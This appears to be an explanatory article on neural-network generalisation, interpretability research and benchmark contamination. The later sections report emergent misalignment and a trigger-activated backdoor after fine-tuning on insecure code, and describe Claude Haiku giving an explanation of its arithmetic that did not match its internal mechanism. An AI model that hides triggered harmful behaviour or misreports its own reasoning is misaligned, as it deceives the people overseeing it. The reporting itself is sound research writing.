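Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the weights. The weights that encode the input numbers made significant use of only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of these six. The weights leading from the hidden units to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers measured the hidden units' activations along the ten corresponding directions, they found the values of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) that step 2 predicts, which accounted for 93–98% of the variation. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

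Patterns like these could be by-products that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also replaced the activations of the 433 units with values calculated from the formulas. The network's loss, a measure of error that depends on the probability it gives the right answer, rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the hidden units' activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

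These tests come close to the stronger of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's two standards because they check the intermediate steps as well as the answers. The account isn't quite complete, since it explains 95% of the variation in the output scores and 79 hidden units don't fit the single-frequency formulas well. But a person can take any sum in the table and follow how the network reaches its answer.

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues also looked for it in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, removing the five frequencies made no difference, because the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the network gradually developed the general method. Its performance on the training sums depended more and more on those frequencies, although it still failed on new sums. From about pass 9,400 to pass 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised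 solution, and the error on new sums finally fell sharply.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, describes the explanation that Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023. A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever gets the same results with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues correctly predicted that a network could also lose its ability to generalise, which they called ungrokking. This can happen if training continues on so few examples that memorising them takes smaller weights than generalising.

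### Different methods for the same sums

Not every network trained on modular addition finds the method in the table above. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention tended to use that method of adding angles, which the paper calls the Clock. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network found another method, which they call the Pizza.

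The Pizza also starts by placing the numbers around a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between a and b. In the example modulo 7, the sums 5 + 4, 6 + 3 and 1 + 1 all give 2. Their halfway points all lie on one line through the centre of the circle, with the point for 1 + 1 on the opposite side of the centre from the other two. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the halfway point is on. This needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can easily compute, whereas the Clock needs multiplication, which attention can do.

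The methods give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. With k = 1, it is 1 for 1 + 1, 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 6 + 3. The correct answer still gets the highest score in all three cases, but its lead over the next-highest score falls from 0.38 for 1 + 1 to 0.08 for 6 + 3. In a Pizza network, this lead is therefore smallest when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

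Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in a trained network. When they kept only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely for certain differences between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

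Many networks did neither. By Zhong and colleagues' strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves. The researchers did not work out how these networks add.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan. They compare this plan to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, the units of each frequency narrow the answer down to a group of candidates, and the network outputs the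 candidate that fits best across all the frequencies.

Their theory also explains why a few frequencies are enough. According to one of their theorems, if four frequencies are chosen at random for modulus 113, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer will score at least 0.4 higher than every wrong one. For a modulus ten times as large, six frequencies are enough. They tested the theory on networks with one to four layers and a wide range of moduli.

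Both papers can be right, because they describe the computation at different levels of detail. The shared plan better captures what networks generally learn from this task. But one still has to find out whether a particular network uses the Clock or the Pizza to predict which sums it is most likely to get wrong.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, looked for the same method in a diffusion model, a different kind of network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. It trained on 90% of the pairs. The researchers kept a + b and b + a together in either the training set or the test set, so that the model could not rely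 on having seen a test pair in reverse order.

The model memorised first and generalised much later, as the transformers had. Kim and colleagues found waves at four main frequencies inside it, which the model combined into the products in step 2. When they trained it on 256 different handwritten versions of each letter, it worked out the arithmetic early in the drawing process, while the image was still noisy, and spent the later steps refining the letter's shape. If they gave it the wrong letter with a lot of noise added, it could still correct the mistake, but not past a certain point. They could predict that point well from how concentrated the waves were.

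### How variety in the training data changes the method

In modular addition, a network moves from memorising to a general method. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a task in which a network can also move from a general method to memorising. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from one of K ten-state chains, and the transformer had to predict the next state.

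It could do this in two ways. The general method counts what followed the current state earlier in the same sequence. In A B A C A B A, the state A has led to B twice and to C once, so B is the better guess. This works for any chain. The memorising method identifies which of the K training chains produced the sequence and uses that chain's memorised probabilities. It needs less of the sequence to predict well, and it works on new sequences from the training chains, but it doesn't work for a new chain.

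The network's final method depended on K. With few chains, it memorised them. Between a first and a second threshold, it found the general method but later memorised the chains and lost the ability to handle new ones. Above the second threshold, the general method appeared to last indefinitely. According to Gibson and colleagues, the first threshold depends on which of two circuits forms first. The general circuit takes the same amount of training to form for any K above that threshold. They suggest that the second threshold is where the network can no longer store and retrieve the chains reliably, though their evidence for this is less direct.

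They also traced both circuits by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the general circuit, the first attention layer records at each position which state came just before it. The second layer uses this record to find the positions that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and reads off the states there. In the memorising circuit, the network builds a summary of the whole sequence and uses it to retrieve the stored probabilities. Both circuits do well on new sequences from the training chains, so a test on those sequences would not show which circuit the network was using.

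### New combinations of familiar parts

Adding two unseen numbers is only mildly novel, because the question always has the same form. Language requires people to put familiar words together in new structures all the time. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks can't explain how people do this. Someone who understands "run", "jump" and "run twice" will also understand "jump twice". They thought this was because people think by applying rules to symbols, and the rule for "twice" works on any verb. Networks, in their view, only learn associations, so a network could learn "run twice" and still fail on "jump twice".

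Walid Saba takes the argument further in a post for Communications of the ACM. He points out that a unit's output of 0.87 could come from infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights. Since nobody can work backwards from the result to its parts, he concludes that nobody can ever explain a network's decisions. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone explaining a particular decision already has the inputs and weights, so they don't need to deduce them from the output. Nanda and colleagues had both, and they found the parts of the computation and how the network combined them.

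The claim about "jump twice" is easier to test. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands, such as "jump left", that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. They tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard choice for translation.

The best network trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right, and a network trained on only 4% still got about 93% right. But when networks were trained only on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones, the best result was 20.8%. When "jump" appeared in training only on its own, while other verbs appeared in every kind of phrase, the best network got just 1.2% of the new phrases with "jump" right.

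The command "run" produced activations similar to those for "look" and "walk", while the activations for "jump" resembled those of no other command. This may explain why what the network had learned about "run twice" didn't extend to "jump". Its accuracy rose gradually as it saw more phrases with "jump", reaching 38.3% with eight phrases and 88.4% with 32. A person who had grasped the rule would need none of these examples. Another network, with "turn left" as the isolated command, reached about 90%, but it failed on "jump right and turn left" despite correctly translating the longer "jump right and turn left twice".

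*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) confirmed these failures in further tests. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues questioned whether SCAN was a good measure. They reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, and found that networks that did well on the original task didn't necessarily do well on the reversed one.

Lake and Baroni later overcame the "jump" problem by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small invented languages. For each language, the network received a few example phrases with their meanings, and then had to interpret new phrases. A word's meaning could change from one language to the next, so memorising meanings did not help. The network had to learn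 how to work out a word's meaning from the examples and combine it with others.

They then gave the network and 25 people the same new language. In one version, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means that the preceding word's circle appears three times, so "dax fep" means three red circles. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network also made similar kinds of mistakes to people, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately included typical human mistakes in its training, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it seems.

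They also used a version of the training without human mistakes on SCAN and on COGS, a set of English sentences to translate into logical formulas. The table compares the resulting error rates with those of the same type of transformer after ordinary training.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training on changing word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN: new phrases with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN: new phrases with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
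| SCAN: new phrases with "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS: known words in new roles | 6.08% | 0.87% |

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success with new combinations of colours and animals. But Lake and Baroni's network got every answer wrong on SCAN commands that required longer action sequences than those in training. It also failed completely on three types of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the network succeeds when a new task resembles those it has practised, even if the combination is new.

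So Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong if they meant that no neural network could combine words systematically, but they have a better case if they meant that nothing about a neural network makes it do so. The transformer that failed on "jump" and the one that succeeded were built from the same standard components, and their training made the difference. A person who learns the word "jump" doesn't seem to need this kind of training, although Lake and Baroni suggest that children may get some of it through years of practice with language.

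### From small networks to large ones

These experiments show that a network can learn a general method and not just a collection of answers, and that in a favourable case people can work out that method in full. The mathematical bounds leave both points open. The experiments do not show how often either happens in large models.

"General" also has a narrow meaning here. The network that adds modulo 113 handles every sum in its table, including those held out for testing, but it has no symbol for 113 or any other number outside that table. Its training was also unusual, because it went through the same few thousand sums many thousands of times under strong weight decay. Developers usually train large language models on far more varied text and repeat most of it only a few times, if at all.

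Nanda and colleagues could also interpret the network's method more easily than they could have on other tasks, because the mathematics of waves and circles naturally describes modular addition and fitted what they found. No such mathematics exists for judging whether an email is rude. Even so, the work took a lot of manual effort, and they warn that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, whereas larger models use more and bigger circuits. Researchers have since traced how a language model adds two-digit numbers, but for most of what such a model does, there is no known correct method to look for.

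Experts can also disagree about how a small network works. McCracken and colleagues report that one group proposed that networks use a single method for both modular addition and reordering objects. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained in the same way on the reordering task and found a different method. If a large model's circuits can also be interpreted in more than one way, checking each interpretation will be much harder than in a small network.

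Larger models can also recall facts without being able to use them together. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to six language models with between 1 billion and 8 billion weights. For example, a model might learn which gene is active in embryos and which drug targets that gene. The models recalled at least 97% of the individual facts, but correctly answered only 5–18% of questions that required combining two facts, such as which drug targets the gene active in embryos. The larger models did not reliably do better.

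The researchers then copied the activations for the subject of the question from one layer of the model to another, without adding any information. With the most effective choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. They chose those layers by checking which ones produced the right answer, so a user could not do this in practice. But the result suggests that the models often contained the necessary facts in layers where the rest of the computation could not use them.

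## Tests of large models on unfamiliar problems

An experimenter who trains a network on modular addition knows exactly which sums it has seen. But developers of large language models train them on a large share of published text and code, and rarely disclose the full contents. When a model answers correctly, an outsider usually can't tell whether it used a general method or reproduced an answer from its training data. Theory offers little help because it is less developed for cases from a different distribution than the training data, as *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) points out. Researchers therefore depend on tests, and they have to find problems that can't have been in the training data.

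### When the answers are in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 faults in open-source Python programs. Human programmers had already reported and repaired them all. The model receives the report and the unrepaired program, and must write its own repair. Automatic tests, which the model doesn't see, check whether the repair works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and developers widely used it to measure models' progress in programming.

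In February 2026 OpenAI advised model developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. The hidden tests for one problem required a new setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the program's makers had added the setting around version 4.1.

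OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over as many as 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Given only a problem's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the repair with the correct line numbers.

This proves that the models had seen some of the problems, but it does not show how much of their scores came from memory. A second finding suggests that memory could matter a lot on the hardest problems. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests accept only repairs that use a particular function name that is not in the problem description. A model that works correctly from the description will usually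 fail such a test, while one that has memorised the original repair can pass.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the set "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. It later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too.

Researchers can also look for memorisation without seeing the training data. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) changed a problem in small ways that a person would ignore and measured how much worse the answers became. They expected memorised answers to get worse suddenly and answers from a general method to get worse gradually, so they defined sensitivity as the largest drop in score between one level of change and the next. A model that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 at four successive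 levels has a sensitivity of 0.6, while one that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 has a sensitivity of only 0.2, although the final score is the same.

They applied this to eight code-writing models and 19 sets of problems. StarCoder's training data included one of these sets, APPS, and the model's sensitivity on it reached 0.8, as the method predicts. On Defects4J, which many researchers suspected had leaked into training data, the models' sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4. But Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can also mean that a model never learned enough to handle the changed problem. Low sensitivity doesn't show that a problem was new either, because networks can learn a general method from examples they have seen.

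### Puzzles designed to be new

Another approach is to write original problems and keep them secret. The AI researcher François Chollet did this in 2019 with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as reflecting every shape or filling in every closed outline, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving it takes no knowledge beyond what young children have, such as what an object is or how to count a few things.

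Language models did badly on these puzzles until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

Keeping the test puzzles secret did not fully protect them. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC uses the same colour codes, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The researchers conclude that the training data contained a lot of ARC material.

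A developer can benefit from this without obtaining the secret puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. The secret puzzles then fall among puzzles the model has trained on, a situation Hasson and colleagues call direct fit. Chollet and colleagues can't determine whether anyone did this deliberately or how much it raised the scores.

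CompressARC, an entry in the foundation's 2025 competition, could not have benefited from such training or remembered any of the answers, because it starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. The network has only 76,000 weights. It searches for a short description of each puzzle, which is a direct use of the preference for simple solutions. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, far fewer than the large models.

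### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make preparation harder. It replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

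The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games. They considered two of their own games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, most of which have mechanics that the public games don't. In terms of the grades of novelty, the games combine familiar parts (objects, symmetry, gravity) in new ways and set new goals.

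Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level. This is the basis for its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not complete them all.

A score on ARC-AGI-3 is not the share of games solved either. If a person typically needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

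(h/a)², with a cap slightly above the human level.

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that finishes only the first two levels, taking twice as many actions as the person on each, gets (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25)/15, or 5%.

The best model at the release scored 0.50%. The table shows the main results since then. The harness is the software that passes each picture to the model and carries out its moves.

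| Model | Date (2026) | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The last two scores differ because of what the model can keep from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted its oldest part. OpenAI switched on two features from its own products, one that retains the private reasoning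 and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. In September it tested Astra with and without them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at least 96.7% with OpenAI's features at every reasoning-effort setting, even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

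The lost reasoning may be only part of the explanation. With reasoning switched off, there should be little or none to retain, yet Astra scored 96.7% in one harness and 35.2% in the other, so the handling of the older record probably matters a great deal. Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, which gave the 17.5%. ARC Prize does not explain this. Perhaps when the model can't reason privately, it works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

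The standard scores are better for measuring progress over the year. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures come from different harnesses. The 99.9% seems more informative about whether Astra can cope with unfamiliar games at all, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and OpenAI's two features are general and give the model no hints about the games.

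Other harnesses do give such hints. With one that researchers designed around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Much of the skill behind the 97.1% score came from the harness's designers.

With OpenAI's features and its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. These results are hard to reconcile with the general claim, made by Ilievski and colleagues in 2024, that systems which learn from data struggle to generalise beyond their training distribution. The claim could still hold if OpenAI trained Astra on large numbers of similar games, which outsiders can't check. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with.

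ARC Prize also published some of Astra's notes. The model invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "shorten8 to1" for a change to the part with colour number 8. People can follow the plan in these notes. But the notes are part of the model's output, so they don't show the internal steps that produced the plan, or whether the model would have played differently without them. In the highest-scoring runs, the model also carried forward private reasoning that ARC Prize could not read.

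### Problems that nobody has solved

Contamination is least likely when nobody knows the answer. A model that proves an open conjecture can't have copied the proof, unless someone published it without other mathematicians noticing. The model may still have assembled the proof from familiar methods, as mathematicians usually do, so the proof is strong evidence that it can combine methods in new ways, but weaker evidence that it is capable of new kinds of thinking.

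OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol solved several such problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns graphs (points joined by lines). The corners and edges of a cube form a graph, and the borders of its six faces are loops that together cover each edge exactly twice. According to the conjecture, every graph has a set of loops like this unless removing a single line would cut one part of the graph off from another. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi reports a similar claim from the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

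Developers benefit from such claims, and a list of successes doesn't show how often the model failed. Even one genuine solution would show that a model can go beyond the answers in its training data. Measuring how reliably it can do so would require choosing a list of open problems in advance and counting every failure.

If OpenAI's claim is right, it also shows that how hard a problem is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. The model that scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can work out in minutes would also have settled a decades-old conjecture. The harness partly explains the low score, but with OpenAI's own settings Sol still scored below the estimated human average on the public games.

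Mathematicians can check every line of a proof, which gives it an advantage over a game score. If the proof is valid, it fully justifies the answer, but it doesn't explain how the network found that answer, just as a published proof doesn't show how a mathematician thought of it.

### Training that generalises in unwanted ways

Developers hope for generalisation in all these tests, but it can also spread a behaviour much further than anyone intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally refuses harmful requests, on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, a user asked for code and received code with a security hole that the answer did not mention.

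Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including proposals that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

In a further experiment, the users in the training examples explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not produce the effect, so the insecure code alone can't have caused it. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger. The resulting model gave harmful answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would have missed the problem.

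Betley and colleagues did not have a full explanation. One proposal is that a language model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of character. Secretly giving someone dangerous code fits a malicious character, so training on it makes the model more likely to play that character everywhere. Providing the same code for a class fits a helpful teacher. Another proposal is that training reaches "be harmful" more easily than "be harmful only when writing code", which would make the effect a result of inductive bias.

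The two proposals are compatible, and the 20% rate isn't evidence for one over the other. Researchers at OpenAI later found support for the first by examining the model's activations. A feature associated with morally dubious characters became more active after this kind of training. Harmful answers became more common when the researchers artificially strengthened the feature and less common when they weakened it.

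## Tracing one answer through a network's activity and weights

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network does modular addition by recognising the mathematics in its weights, but researchers can't rely on doing this for a large model. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published a method that doesn't require it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses that method to draw attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

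### How to draw an attribution graph

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts one token at a time. A transformer's attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Superposition would probably make a diagram of the MLPs' units hard to read.

The team therefore trained a second network to stand in for Haiku's MLP layers. It takes the same activations and learns to give the same output, but it has 30 million features in place of the original units. It is trained to favour having only a few features active at once. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it.

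The substitute only approximates the original model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports a test on a smaller 18-layer model in which the best substitute chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test left out easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

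For each prompt, the researchers measure the gap between the substitute and the original, then add it back as "error nodes". Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size shows how much the features miss. The researchers also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and treat them as given. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that one prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two networks take the same steps.

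Once the attention patterns are fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.6. The arrow between them in the graph then has a strength of 1.2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 0.5 and an error node subtracts 0.2, "say Austin" receives 1.5 in total and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

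About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output, which typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so they group features with similar meanings and roles by hand to make a diagram small enough to read.

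The diagram is still a hypothesis about Haiku, since it was drawn from a different network. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in Haiku and check whether the other features and the output change as the diagram predicts. They finalize the labels and groups before measuring the results. Some of these checks are weaker than they look, because the procedure holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output.

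### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". A person would work out the state and then recall its capital. A network could instead have stored a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" after training on similar sentences.

The graph contained both an indirect and a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the indirect route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group that favours naming a capital. Those two groups together activated "say Austin". Some "Dallas" features also pushed towards "Austin" without going through "Texas".

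Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in Haiku by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their usual values, a stronger change than switching them off. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", "say a capital" weakened while "Texas" hardly changed. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

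In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned only Dallas. A model that relied entirely on a stored link between Dallas and Austin would not have done this. The test does not measure how much that link contributes when nobody intervenes. Swapping in a place that is not a US state required a stronger intervention, which may mean that such places fit less naturally into this route.

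In Haiku, "Texas" became active early enough for later layers to combine it with "capital", whereas the facts that Dai and colleagues' models failed to combine became active too late.

### 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds two-digit numbers. To learn what each feature did, they recorded its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths running side by side:

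- The first path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and that leads to one for sums near 92.
- The second works out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and that leads to one for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens, as children learn to do at school. Carrying is unnecessary because the first path already estimates the whole sum.

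The researchers asked Haiku how it got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They also drew the graph for the answer it gave in that same conversation, and found the same features as before. The graph is incomplete, so the researchers can't rule out a carrying step, but the reply left out both of the paths they had found. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku acquired the two abilities separately, learning to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while training directly shaped how it adds.

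The feature for "6 plus 9" is an entry in a stored addition table. Haiku uses it for all 200 sums, out of 10,000, in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Haiku has stored the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, but it isn't only memorising, because it can apply that fact to sums it hasn't seen before.

The same feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises. One of the texts that activated it most was a table of astronomical measurements. The earlier observations in the table had each lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the latest had begun at minute 6. The feature became active where the model had to predict the minute when that observation ended, which was 45.

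Another text was a list of references to scientific articles, including one in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960 and numbers its volumes by year, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The "6 plus 9" feature was active just before the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the addition table helped to produce the answer, although Haiku may also have read the reference in training and remembered the date.

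This is the clearest evidence so far of how fixed weights can deal with a new case. A network doesn't have to store the publication date of every volume of every journal if it has a general part for adding final digits and can connect that part to stored information about the journal. The result of an addition can also feed into a further step. On a line of code that multiplies 4 + 5 by 3, the features for "4 + 5" promoted the answer 9, but they also activated features that used the 9 as a step towards 27.

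Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how Haiku recognises that a list of references requires addition, or how it picks the numbers to add. That is arguably the harder part of the problem. They also think their method understates how widely the model reuses its parts, because the substitute model may split one part of the original into several features that look unrelated.

### How much a graph leaves out

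The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they warn are a biased sample. Even in those cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Many features in a graph are also necessary but uninformative. In the graph for 36 + 59, a large share of the features indicate only that the prompt is about numbers or that the answer should be a number.

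When a graph lacks a step, it can be hard to tell whether the model didn't take that step or the method failed to detect it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers also activated features for a chosen word at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the substitute may have had no feature for the planned word.

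Another gap is that a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why, because attention is taken as given. When Haiku had to name the opposite of "small" in French, features for "opposite" seem to have affected the answer largely by changing which words the attention layers drew on. The graph could not show this crucial step.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, but cautioned that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the team's summary for general readers, says that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

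### Automatic labels and backup parts

A trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and longer to test it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the labelling and most of the grouping. The program calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to a unit's activation, and how much that unit contributed to each likely next word. It then groups units whose numbers are similar in both sets, although a person still chooses the number of groups. One language model describes each group in words, and another tries to predict the group's numbers from the description alone.

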